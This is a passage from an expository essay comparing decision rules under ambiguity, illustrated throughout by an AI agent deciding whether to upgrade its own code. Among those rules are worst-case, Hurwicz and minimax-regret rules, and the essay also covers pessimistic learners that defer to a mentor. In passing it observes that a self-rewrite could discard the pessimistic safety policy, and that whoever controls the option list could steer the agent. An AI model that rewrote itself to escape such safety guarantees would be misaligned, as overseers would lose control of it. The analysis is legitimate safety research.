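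Bayesians reply that a credence can be precise without being firm. In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes represented firmness by a distribution over the probabilities that an agent might settle on once it had all the evidence. *The Ap Distribution*, an essay explaining this idea, compares a coin known to be fair with one that lands the same way every time, though nobody knows which way. The probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2 for both. After one toss of each, it is still 1/2 for the fair coin but 0 or 1 for the other. The mean of the distribution is the agent's present credence, and its spread indicates how far new evidence could move that credence.

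The same contrast arises with upgrades. Suppose one agent knows from a very long record that p is 0.122, and another has the 80/20 prior, which has the same mean. Both should refuse today. If the second agent then watches six comparable upgrades succeed, with each outcome independent given p, its credence in p = 0.15 falls from 80% to about 62%. Its mean for p falls to about 0.096, so it should now accept, while the first agent should still refuse. A free test that reveals p is worth 1.8 to the second agent and nothing to the first.

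Firmness therefore affects how an agent should investigate and how quickly it should change its mind, which answers much of Keynes's worry. It does not answer Norton's, since the figures 80% and 20% are themselves precise and the evidence in the standard case does not support them either. It also does not help when the agent has run out of tests and a failed upgrade would leave nobody to revise the estimate. An agent that knows p must then make the same choice as one that has guessed the mean of p. A Bayesian accepts that result, but anyone who rejects it needs a rule that does not reduce the range to its mean.

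## What do worst-case rules advise?

The simplest rule that avoids averaging over the range is maximin, which goes back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics. It ignores the range and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. In the standard case, upgrading may end at −90 and refusing ends at 0, so an agent that follows maximin refuses.

A larger gain would not change the agent's decision. If a sound upgrade were worth a million instead of 10, the worst outcome of upgrading would still be −90. Better evidence would not change the decision either unless it ruled out failure completely, so the agent would refuse even if the probability of failure were one in a billion. In practice it would accept hardly anything beyond what a Gödel machine accepts, since only something like a proof can rule out failure.

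### From worst outcomes to worst expectations

Maxmin expected utility is also pessimistic, but it uses what the agent knows about the probabilities. The agent calculates the expected utility of each option under every probability function in its credal set, takes the lowest figure for each option, and picks the option whose lowest figure is highest. If C is the credal set and u the utility function, the value of an option f is

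V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where E_P is the expectation under P. In the standard case the lowest figure for upgrading comes from p = 0.15, where the expected utility is −5. Refusing is worth 0 under every function, so this agent refuses too. But it would change its mind if a sound upgrade were worth more than about 15.9, or if new evidence brought the top of the range below 0.10.

The rule has a well-known foundation. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived it from six conditions on an agent's preferences. Four are common in decision theory:

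- The agent can compare any two options, and its preferences are transitive.
- Preferences are continuous, so a small enough change in probabilities does not reverse a strict preference.
- An option that is at least as good in every possible state is at least as good overall.
- The agent is not indifferent among all options.

The other two axioms, certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion, replace the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Independence requires an agent that prefers f to g to also prefer a lottery between f and any third option h to the same lottery with g in place of f. Certainty-independence requires this only when h has the same value in every state. Uncertainty aversion requires an agent that is indifferent between two options to like a lottery between them at least as much as either one.

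A second upgrade shows how the two rules work. Suppose upgrade A is the one in the standard case, with failure probability p. Upgrade B relies on the opposite technical assumption, so it fails with probability 0.16 − p. The agent can adopt only one of them.

| Failure probability of A | Value of A | Value of B | Value of a coin toss between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +9 | −5 | +2 |
| 0.08 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
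| 0.15 | −5 | +9 | +2 |

Each upgrade has a worst expectation of −5, so the agent would rather refuse than adopt either. Yet it would gladly let a fair coin choose between them, because the coin toss is worth +2 whatever p is. The unknown parts cancel out. Tossing a coin between A and refusing doesn't help, since refusing has a fixed value and cancels nothing. (After the coin lands, the agent again faces a single upgrade with a worst expectation of −5, and it may want to back out.)

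A Bayesian agent would never refuse both upgrades. Their failure probabilities add up to 0.16, so under any single probability function at least one of them is 0.08 or lower, and that upgrade is worth at least +2.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies the conditions exactly when it ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability functions, and that its preferences determine the set. An agent can't use the theorem to work out which set its evidence supports. Two agents with the same evidence could satisfy every condition while one used a range of 0.01 to 0.15 and the other used 0.05 to 0.08. The conditions also don't show that an agent ought to be averse to uncertainty. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer the rule as one conceivable explanation of Ellsberg's choices, and they defend certainty-independence by arguing that people can picture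 a mixture with a fixed result more easily than one with an arbitrary result.

The two worst-case rules are closely related, even though they give −90 and −5 in the standard case. Wald had in mind a statistician who doesn't know which distribution the data come from. If the credal set contains the distributions that this statistician thinks possible, Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms imply Wald's criterion. The two results differ because the agent gets −90 if it takes the worst case over success and failure, but −5 if it takes the worst case over values of p.

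### Giving the best case some weight

Both rules ignore how well things might go. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise, which weights the worst case by a number α between 0 and 1 and the best case by 1 − α. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) applies it to expected utilities:

value = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility).

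In the standard case, upgrading is worth −5α + 9(1 − α) = 9 − 14α. The agent upgrades if α is below 9/14 (about 0.64). With α = 1 the rule is maxmin expected utility, and with α = 1/2 upgrading is worth +2.

The agent now needs a value for α. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports Strat's proposal to interpret α as the agent's subjective probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly. This helps the agent little, because it had no basis for a credence about p and now needs one about α. For a single upgrade with a safe alternative, choosing α amounts to choosing p, because the agent acts as if p were 0.01 + 0.14α. The break-even probability of 0.10 corresponds to α = 9/14.

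One can instead treat α as part of the agent's temperament, like a taste for caution. The rule still differs from expected utility when there are several options, because the agent looks for each option's worst case separately. With α = 0.7, upgrades A and B are each worth −0.8, so the agent refuses both, although no single value of p would justify refusing both.

The weight doesn't have to be constant. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts how Hurwicz, later with Kenneth Arrow, characterized the whole family of rules that use only the best and worst cases. For example, an agent could use a larger α when the best and worst cases are further apart, and so be more cautious when more is at stake.

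### When staying the same is also dangerous

So far refusing has been worth 0, which assumes that the present program is safe. Suppose instead that the unmodified agent has a flaw that the upgrade would remove, and that this flaw will otherwise ruin the agent with some probability q between 0 and 0.30, at the same loss of 90. Refusing then has an expected utility of −90q, which ranges from 0 down to −27. The lowest expected utility of upgrading is still −5, so an agent that follows maxmin expected utility upgrades.

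A small hazard is enough to change the verdict, because refusing has the lower worst expectation once the top of the range for q exceeds 5/90, or about 0.056. Under maximin the two options tie, because both can end at −90. If the agent breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, it upgrades, since +10 is better than 0.

In this situation a worst-case rule can recommend the option that a Bayesian would think more dangerous. A Bayesian whose mean is 0.01 for q and 0.12 for p values refusing at −0.9 and upgrading at −2, and so refuses. An agent with the same ranges that follows maxmin expected utility compares the worst cases, −27 for refusing and −5 for upgrading, and so upgrades, even though the Bayesian estimates that upgrading makes ruin twelve times as likely.

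In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly warns regulators that eliminating one worst case may create uncertain risks of its own. Worst-case rules therefore favor refusal only when the agent has good reason to think its present program is safe. An agent that examines every new program for flaws but never examines the old one will nearly always refuse to upgrade, because of this uneven scrutiny rather than the rule itself.

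### Soares's objections

In *Knightian uncertainty*, Nate Soares rejects maxmin expected utility altogether. Soares first objects that it fails to provide caution, and illustrates this with a game involving two boxes. Each box has two drawers, A and B, and each drawer contains a bet. The player has one of the boxes, doesn't know which, and must choose a drawer.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
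| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,300 (average +$3) | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,500 (average +$5) | Gain $10 |

In this Game of Drawers, the player knows the odds inside the drawers but has no probability for which box they have. Soares expects most people to choose drawer B. If dollars stand for utilities, though, the worst-case expected utility is +3 for drawer A and +2 for drawer B. A player who follows maxmin expected utility therefore chooses A and loses $1,000 in 99 games out of 100. The rule applies worst-case reasoning only to which box the player has, and uses ordinary expected utility for the known odds.

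The same thing happens with upgrades. An agent that follows the rule accepts an upgrade with a known failure probability of 0.09, because its expected value is +1. It refuses one whose failure probability lies between 0.01 and 0.11, because the lowest expected value in that range is −1. So the rule is the wrong one to adopt as protection against ruin. Maximin does provide that protection, and it selects drawer B in the Game of Drawers.

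The game is weaker as an argument for expected utility. A Bayesian whose credence in Box 1 was above 5/6 would also choose drawer A. Soares would handle gambles that look reckless by putting the caution into the utilities, but someone who follows maxmin expected utility can do that too.

Soares's second complaint is about humility. Suppose a tennis match is over, and a trusted friend gives someone a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if Anabel won. Until they work out whether the sentence is true, they may feel that their credence should be either 0 or 1, without knowing which. If they put both values in their credal set and follow maxmin expected utility, they will refuse a bet at a billion to one, even if they can choose which player to back, because for either player, one of the values makes losing the stake certain.

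This objection is serious for self-upgrades because the program's code already determines whether many upgrades will work. An agent that reasoned "the code is either sound or it isn't, so p is either 0 or 1" would have a worst expectation of −90 for every upgrade, so maxmin expected utility would reduce to maximin.

In the tennis case, the bettor can partly escape the problem by tossing a fair coin to choose which player to back, since the bookmaker allows either. Whoever won, the bettor then has an even chance of collecting a billion times the stake, so the worst-case expected payoff is enormous. This works only because there are two bets and one wins if the other loses. An agent considering a single upgrade has no such pair and could only toss the coin between upgrading and refusing.

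Finally, Soares argues that the rule wrongly treats a gap in the agent's knowledge as a feature of the world. A Bayesian agent plays defensively only when it has reason to suspect an adversary, while an agent that follows maxmin expected utility keeps assuming the worst no matter how often things turn out well.

A defender can answer that the rule gives a guarantee without requiring anyone to believe in a hostile world. If the true probabilities are anywhere in the credal set, the agent's expected utility is at least the figure it calculated. That is a real benefit, but it requires a sacrifice, which may be absurdly large when the credal set is wide, as the bet at a billion to one shows. Soares also grants that the rule can be a useful habit for people, since they are overconfident and most goods have diminishing returns. Diminishing returns don't support the rule in the standard case, where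 the payoffs are already utilities. Overconfidence may still be a reason to use it, since an upgrade that looked best among many probably owes some of its apparent promise to luck.

### Limiting the credal set

The best reply to the bet at a billion to one is that the credal set was too wide, because an agent doesn't have to include every probability that logic allows. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein discusses, would count only realistic threats when applying a worst-case rule. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because an agent that can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must know something about its probability after all.

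The agent could set the limit statistically. Suppose it has watched 35 comparable upgrades, all of which succeeded, and it keeps only the values of p that a statistical test on this record does not reject. At 95% confidence, the highest remaining value is about 0.082, so the worst expectation is +1.8 and the agent upgrades. At 99% confidence, the highest value is about 0.123, so the worst expectation is −2.3 and the agent refuses.

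This agent's verdict depends on an endpoint, and so on the confidence level used to set it. The evidence does not determine that level, just as it did not determine the mean behind the Bayesian's verdict. The endpoint is somewhat easier to defend than the mean when there is a record, because the agent can state how often its method would mislead it. Without a record, the agent has to set the endpoint by judgment.

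### When maximin is a reasonable choice

Defenders of maximin rarely recommend it for every decision. The political philosopher John Rawls, who used it to argue for principles of justice, called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Sunstein sets out Rawls's three conditions:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
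- The other options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

The standard case meets the third condition, assuming that −90 is unacceptable. It meets the first only in part, since the agent knows that p is at most 0.15. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty and thinks it is much more common than complete ignorance. It is doubtful that the case meets the second condition, because a utility of 10 already measures how much the agent cares about the gain, so the agent can't regard it as worthless. At most, it can say that the gain is small compared with the loss.

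Many economists object that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein rejects this objection for cases of complete ignorance, because it assumes probabilities that the chooser lacks, but he allows that the objection may hold under bounded uncertainty. If an agent knew that p was between 0.0002 and 0.0005, the upgrade would be worth at least +9.95 in expectation, yet an agent following maximin would still reject it. This counts against maximin but not against maxmin expected utility, under which the agent would accept the upgrade.

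Sunstein also objects that maximin can misdirect a limited budget. Suppose a society faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other extremely bad hazards that are up to 90% likely, and removing any of them is expensive. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the likely hazards. An agent could make the same mistake by using all its resources to check one upgrade and leaving known bugs in its present program unfixed.

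Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule does not mean sacrificing a great deal. Someone can often judge these things without probabilities. Sunstein thinks strong precautions are reasonable where catastrophe is possible and waiting for more information would be unwise, even if the precautions turn out to be excessive. By this test, refusing an upgrade that offers a slight increase in speed and could destroy the agent is easier to defend than refusing one that might cure most of the agent's faults.

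### A pessimistic learner

Researchers have also built worst-case rules into artificial agents. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized learner that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. It starts with a prior over a large set of world-models, each of which predicts the results of any series of actions, and updates the prior by Bayes' rule.

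To choose an action, the learner adds world-models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a fixed threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. This is maxmin expected utility with a rule for limiting the credal set. Suppose an agent in the standard case has credence 0.96 that p is 0.01 and 0.04 that p is 0.15. It upgrades if β = 0.95, because it considers only the first possibility, but refuses if β = 0.97, because it considers both.

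A learner this pessimistic would hardly ever try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step the learner randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor according to its credences. It lets the mentor choose the action if the modelled mentor would beat the learner's worst-case figure in that world by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case figure is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

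Their main safety theorem is that, for any event that has not yet happened, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will probably never be the first to cause it.

1. Take the true world-model and build a gloomy copy. The copy makes the same predictions until the event happens, after which the reward is zero forever.
2. As long as the event has not happened, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the gloomy copy never loses credence relative to the true model.
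3. If β is close enough to 1, the gloomy copy therefore probably stays among the models that the learner considers.
4. Any action that causes the event then has a worst-case value of 0. The learner picks another action or, if every action has a worst-case value of 0, leaves the choice to the mentor.

The learner avoids causing the event itself with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior credence in the gloomy copy. If w is 0.001, a β of 0.999 guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999. Nobody has to describe the event in advance or even recognize it when it happens, though some program must be able to detect it within set limits on time and memory.

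An agent's first self-upgrade is an event of this kind. In one possible model, everything goes on as before until the agent rewrites its code, and then all reward stops. Nothing the agent observes before the upgrade is evidence against this model. The theorem applies to sound and ruinous novelties alike, so a sufficiently pessimistic learner would probably never make the first upgrade on its own initiative, however good the upgrade was.

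The mentor can make the first upgrade instead. If rewards continue afterwards, the agent can discard that pessimistic model but not others, such as one in which the first rewrite of the decision procedure is fatal. So the arrangement passes the original problem on to the mentor, who may have no better estimate of p. It also protects only an agent that keeps following the pessimistic policy. A rewrite could replace that policy, and the theorem does not cover a successor that follows a different one.

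Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the learner's models, and they offer no practical algorithm except for very simple sets of models. They also cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism in a learning agent did more harm than good. Their own learner is less extreme because it considers only the more probable models, but the theorem holds only when β is close to 1, which brings back much of the pessimism.

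### An experiment with traps

Cohen and Hutter's assumption that the true world is among the models is hard to satisfy when the world contains other agents as complex as the learner. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, drops this assumption. Its hypotheses may describe only part of the world and treat the rest as Knightian uncertainty. The agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has them, assumes the worst about the rest, and updates its beliefs by a special rule meant to keep its plans consistent over time.

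In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this type and tested it on bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between arms that pay out with unknown probabilities.

In one test, arm 1 paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile process reset both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent compared the lowest probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulled arm 2. Some priors led a Bayesian agent to favor arm 1, but a uniform prior would also have led it to arm 2, so the experiment shows a difference in what the agents must assume more than in what they do.

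The infra-Bayesian agent never switches, even if arm 1 gives a higher reward round after round. In the least favorable case, it gets 0.4 per step when it could have had 0.7. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because a hostile process could make arm 1 look attractive until the agent chose it. If no such process exists, the agent gives up reward for no benefit. An agent that treated upgrades the same way, with a new p between 0.01 and 0.15 for each, would learn nothing from watching a thousand succeed. To learn from the record, it has to assume that comparable upgrades have something in common.

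A second test allowed the agent to learn. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the 0.7 arm was also a trap that sometimes lost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary credences about which arm was the 0.7 arm but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents also had a prior over whether the world was risky, and it was sometimes badly wrong. Regret here is the expected reward of the best policy for someone who knows the true world, minus the agent's expected reward.

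| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When nearly all worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. A third agent, also Bayesian, explored more because it acted on a world-model drawn at random from its credences. With the wrong prior, it did almost as badly, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided every catastrophe by staying away from the better arm, but its median regret was about a hundred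 times that of the Bayesian agent.

The experiment supports worst-case reasoning for an agent that may be badly wrong about how common traps are and would lose a great deal if it were. It doesn't show that worst-case reasoning does better than cautious Bayesian reasoning, because a Bayesian agent that expected traps got identical results in the risky worlds. The problems were also very simple, with a handful of outcomes and no planning over several steps.

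### What the rules cost to compute

In the standard case, the agent can find the worst expectation by checking the two ends of the range. With many options and possible outcomes, the calculation can become very hard. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* adds that the Hurwicz rule is harder to compute than maxmin expected utility, unless α is 0 or 1.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026) examine how hard robust bandit problems are for a learner in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm, and an adversary picks the actual distribution from that set each round. The learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but aims to do as well, on average, as someone who does and who picks the arm with the highest worst-case expected reward.

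They found that a learner can do this efficiently when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball in ordinary space and linear equations describe the constraints on the average outcome. The learner's computing time then grows only as a power of the number of rounds T and the size of the problem. Its total shortfall grows roughly as the square root of T, and no learner can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

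Small changes to this case make the problem NP-hard, which means that an efficient solution would also give efficient solutions to a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. This happens, for instance, if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape of the set of all probability distributions over a finite list) or if the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when one knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

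These results are less discouraging for an agent that has only a short list of upgrades. Kosoy and Pathak note that a standard algorithm is efficient with finitely many arms. The hard cases arise when an agent searches a large, structured space of possible programs.

All these guarantees apply to a learner that can make up for its mistakes over many rounds. Cohen and Hutter point out that no such guarantee is possible in environments with traps from which the agent cannot recover, and a ruinous self-upgrade is such a trap.

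## What does minimax regret advise?

Worst-case rules don't count what an agent gives up by refusing an upgrade that would have worked. In 1951 Leonard Savage described a rule, minimax regret, that counts this loss too. The regret of an option in a given state of the world is the best utility available in that state minus the option's utility. The agent chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains regret as a measure of how much the agent loses by not knowing the true state.

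In the standard case, the agent can start with the two bare outcomes, success and failure:

| Option | Regret if the upgrade is sound | Regret if it fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Refuse | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent refuses, as it would under maximin, but under minimax regret a large enough gain would reverse that choice. If a sound upgrade were worth 100, refusing would carry a regret of 100 and the agent would upgrade. Like maximin, this version of the rule ignores probabilities.

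### Regret over a range of probabilities

To use what it knows about p, the agent can treat each admissible value of p as a possible state and compare expected utilities:

| Option | Regret at p = 0.01 | Regret at p = 0.10 | Regret at p = 0.15 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Now the agent upgrades, whereas under maxmin expected utility it would refuse.

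The advice depends on how much the agent's imaginary rival knows. In this table, the rival knows p but not whether the upgrade will fail. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, use a rival who knows the outcome. They average the regrets from the first table under each probability function and compare each option's highest average. Upgrading has an expected regret of 90p, which is at most 13.5, and refusing has an expected regret of 10(1 − p), which is at most 9.9, so the agent refuses.

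Both versions agree with expected utility when p is known, so neither is obviously the correct one. The first counts only the loss from not knowing p. The second also counts bad luck that knowing p would not have prevented, which seems unfair if failure depends on future accidents. It seems less unfair if the upgrade's code already determines whether it will work, because then a better reasoner could have known the outcome. An agent that adopts minimax regret still has to choose between the two versions, and in the standard case that choice determines whether it upgrades.

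### The midpoint result

Manski measures regret in the first way, which gives a simple test for two options. Let the failure probability lie between a and b, and let p* = G/(G + L) be the break-even probability.

1. The expected utility of upgrading is G − (G + L)p, which equals (G + L)(p* − p).
2. Upgrading has its largest regret at the top of the range, where it is (G + L)(b − p*).
3. Refusing has its largest regret at the bottom, where it is (G + L)(p* − a).
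4. Upgrading has the smaller of the two when b − p* < p* − a, which means (a + b)/2 < p*.

So the agent upgrades exactly when the midpoint of the range is below the break-even probability p*. If the whole range lies on one side of p*, the same option is best under every probability function in the range, and the midpoint rule selects it. In the standard case the midpoint is 0.08 and the break-even probability is 0.10, so the agent upgrades.

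A Bayesian with a uniform prior would make the same choice, as would an agent using the Hurwicz rule with α = 1/2. But the minimax-regret agent doesn't have to defend a uniform prior. Its regrets also stay the same if it restates the range as 7 to 100 upgrades per failure, while a Bayesian who puts a uniform prior on the restated range gets a different answer.

The agent has to justify both ends of its range. It would refuse the upgrade if the range ran from 0.01 to 0.20 or from 0.06 to 0.15, because the midpoint of each is 0.105. The sensitivity to the lower end is awkward. Suppose the agent starts with the range 0.06 to 0.15, and someone persuades it that p might be as low as 0.01. The midpoint falls to 0.08 and the agent accepts the upgrade, although it has learned only that the upgrade might be very safe, and the worst case is as bad as before.

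When the value of refusing is uncertain too, the agent picks the option whose range of expected utility has the higher midpoint, provided that any value in one range can occur with any value in the other. The flawed program considered earlier would ruin the agent with a probability between 0 and 0.30 if left alone, so refusing is worth between −27 and 0, with a midpoint of −13.5. Upgrading is worth between −5 and +9, with a midpoint of +2, so the agent upgrades.

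Under total ignorance, p ranges from 0 to 1, so the midpoint is 1/2. The break-even probability exceeds 1/2 exactly when the gain exceeds the loss, so the test gives the same answer as the table of bare outcomes. An agent that knew nothing about p would accept a possible gain of 91 against a possible loss of 90. A Bayesian with a 50% credence in failure would do the same, though the choice may look reckless.

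### Upgrading with a probability of 9/14

The agent can lower its largest regret from 5 to about 3.2 by randomizing. If it upgrades with probability r, its regret is 5r at p = 0.15 and 9(1 − r) at p = 0.01. The two are equal, at about 3.2, when r = 9/14, or about 0.64. Any other value of r makes one of them larger.

Randomizing also helps under Halpern and Leung's version of regret, but the best probability of upgrading there is only 0.10. Upgrading with that probability lowers the largest expected regret from 9.9 to 9.0.

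Manski gives the same formula for a planner who must divide a population between two treatments of uncertain value. The planner gives some people each treatment so that no single mistake affects everyone. An agent that runs as 14 separate copies could sensibly do the same, upgrading nine and leaving five alone. If the upgrade turned out to be ruinous, the five would survive. Manski assumes that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome. The agent would need to assume something similar about its copies, and that assumption fails if a ruined copy can interfere with the others.

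A single agent either upgrades or doesn't, so it can use nine-fourteenths only as a probability of upgrading. The largest regret of 3.2 is an average over many draws from a random device, which the agent will never make. Suppose it draws once and the result is to upgrade. Obeying has a largest regret of 5, refusing has 9, and drawing again has 3.2. If the agent applies minimax regret afresh after each result, it will keep drawing forever. To act at all, it has to commit to the first result, even though minimax regret would then favor another draw.

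One could forbid randomizing, but Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, doubts that a ban would mean much, because a chooser can randomize mentally. In statistics, randomizing is often necessary. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* studies choices where even unlimited data would leave the better treatment in doubt.

This 2023 paper shows that, for a large class of such choices, every minimax-regret rule randomizes for some possible data, while maximin often leads to rules that ignore the data. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) finds that randomizing can be optimal whether one assesses regret before or after seeing the data, although the two assessments generally lead to different choices.

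### A third option changes the choice

Suppose the agent now notices a third option, rebuilding its compiler (the program that turns its code into a form the machine can run). If upgrades rarely fail, the compiler is probably fine and the work would be wasted. If they fail often, the compiler is probably the cause and rebuilding it would be worthwhile.

| Option | Value at p = 0.01 | Value at p = 0.15 | Regret at p = 0.01 | Regret at p = 0.15 | Largest regret |
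|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | +9 | −5 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Rebuild the compiler | −10 | +6 | 19 | 0 | 19 |

Adding the option to rebuild the compiler switches the agent from upgrading to refusing, even though it doesn't choose to rebuild and the payoffs of upgrading and refusing are unchanged. The third option matters only because it raises the best available value at p = 0.15 from 0 to 6, which adds 6 to the regret of upgrading there. Economists call this menu dependence. Expected utility and maxmin expected utility avoid it because under both rules an option's value doesn't depend on the alternatives.

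The effect persists when the agent can randomize. With only the first two options, the agent does best to refuse with a probability of about 0.36 and upgrade otherwise. When it can also rebuild the compiler, it does best to upgrade with a probability of about 0.63 and rebuild otherwise, and it never simply refuses.

Many decision theorists consider menu dependence irrational. Nehring illustrates their complaint with two fruit baskets that each hold an apple and a pear, plus a banana in one and a mango in the other. The apple is the same in both, so nobody can consistently judge the apple best in one basket and the pear best in the other. Menu dependence also raises a practical worry for self-upgrades, since anyone who controls the list of options can steer the agent by adding one that it will never take. Even without interference, an agent that keeps thinking of new options may keep changing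 its mind about the old ones.

Nehring nevertheless defends some menu dependence with a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that a religious life is worth choosing because the possible reward is so great. A secular life is worth −10 if some god exists and 0 if none does. Following a particular faith is worth +9 if its own god exists, −11 if a rival god exists and −1 if there is no god. The chooser has no idea how probable each of these cases is.

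With one faith available, the religious life may well look attractive. Now suppose there are m equally credible faiths. The chooser has no reason to favor one, so it can only pick at random. If some god exists, a random pick is worth

9/m − 11(m − 1)/m = −11 + 20/m,

which is less than −10 when m is greater than 20. A random pick is also worse than a secular life if no god exists, so with more than 20 faiths the secular life is better in every case. To follow one faith anyway, the chooser would have to act as if its god had a probability of at least 5% while its equally credible rivals had less. This argument against choosing a faith disappears if only one is available, so the right choice between that faith and a secular life can depend on what else is on offer.

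Minimax regret fits this pattern. With one faith available, the largest regret is 1 for following it and 19 for a secular life, so the rule advises following the faith. With several, the largest regret is 20 for each faith and 19 for a secular life, so it advises a secular life.

Nehring's general point is that it is reasonable to require consistency in judgments about which option is best. An agent whose credal set is divided can make no further judgments of this kind. It can still ask which choice it could best support given the alternatives, and the answer may reasonably depend on the menu.

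This is a good reply to the claim that menu dependence is always irrational, but it gives less support to the agent in the compiler example. Pascal's chooser faces many equally credible options, so picking one would be arbitrary. The agent's three options have no such symmetry, so its change of mind needs some other defense. Nehring also does not defend minimax regret itself. Nehring's own rule is to toss a fair coin between any two options that the credal set does not rank, whatever the stakes, so in the standard case it would give upgrading a probability of 1/2 instead of 9/14.

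### Options that the agent has already given up

Menu dependence causes a further difficulty when an agent makes several decisions in a row. Earlier decisions close off some options, and the agent must decide whether to still count those options when it calculates regret.

Halpern and Leung illustrate the problem with a student who has an exam in two days. The student can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. The exam may be hard or easy. These utilities satisfy their conditions:

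| Plan | Utility if hard | Utility if easy | Largest regret today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The student follows minimax regret and plays today, intending to study tomorrow. The next day, studying on both days is no longer possible. If the student drops that option from the menu, studying has a largest regret of 4, which occurs if the exam is easy, and playing has a largest regret of 2. So the student plays again, abandoning the plan without having learned anything new about the exam. If the student keeps the lost option on the menu, the largest regret is 6 for studying and 8 for playing, so the student studies as planned.

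An agent could postpone an upgrade in the same way. It might plan to do other work today and test the upgrade tomorrow, then find tomorrow that testing no longer minimizes regret.

Halpern and Leung prove that an agent that minimizes expected regret will never reverse its plans in this way if it keeps every lost option on the menu and learns nothing new. They also show that ignoring lost options can make the agent reverse its plans. In their example, two problems are identical after the first step except for an option the agent has already rejected. The best initial plans for the two problems require different second steps. An agent that ignores the rejected option cannot tell the problems apart at that point, so it must break its plan in one of them.

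Many decision theorists would object to keeping lost options, because they think a rational agent should consider only what it can still do. A self-modifying agent would also have to pass the list of lost options on to its successor, which might otherwise abandon the plan that led to its creation. When the agent learns something new, keeping the list no longer guarantees that it will follow its original plan. In another version of the example, the student finds out whether the exam is hard or easy and decides to play in either case, even though the original plan was to study.

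The same paper uses a version of regret that lets the agent learn from experience. Each probability function has a weight between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the expected regret under each function by its weight. After each observation, it reduces the weights of the functions that made the observation less likely. If every value of p in the standard case starts with a weight of 1, Halpern and Leung's rule makes the agent refuse, because the largest weighted regret is 13.5 for upgrading and 9.9 for refusing. After the agent has watched three comparable upgrades succeed, the weight of p = 0.15 falls to about 0.63. The largest weighted regret of upgrading is then about 8.5, while that of refusing is still 9.9, so the agent upgrades. Three successes are weak evidence, and they change the decision only because the two regrets were close at the start.

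### Regret for agents with incomplete models

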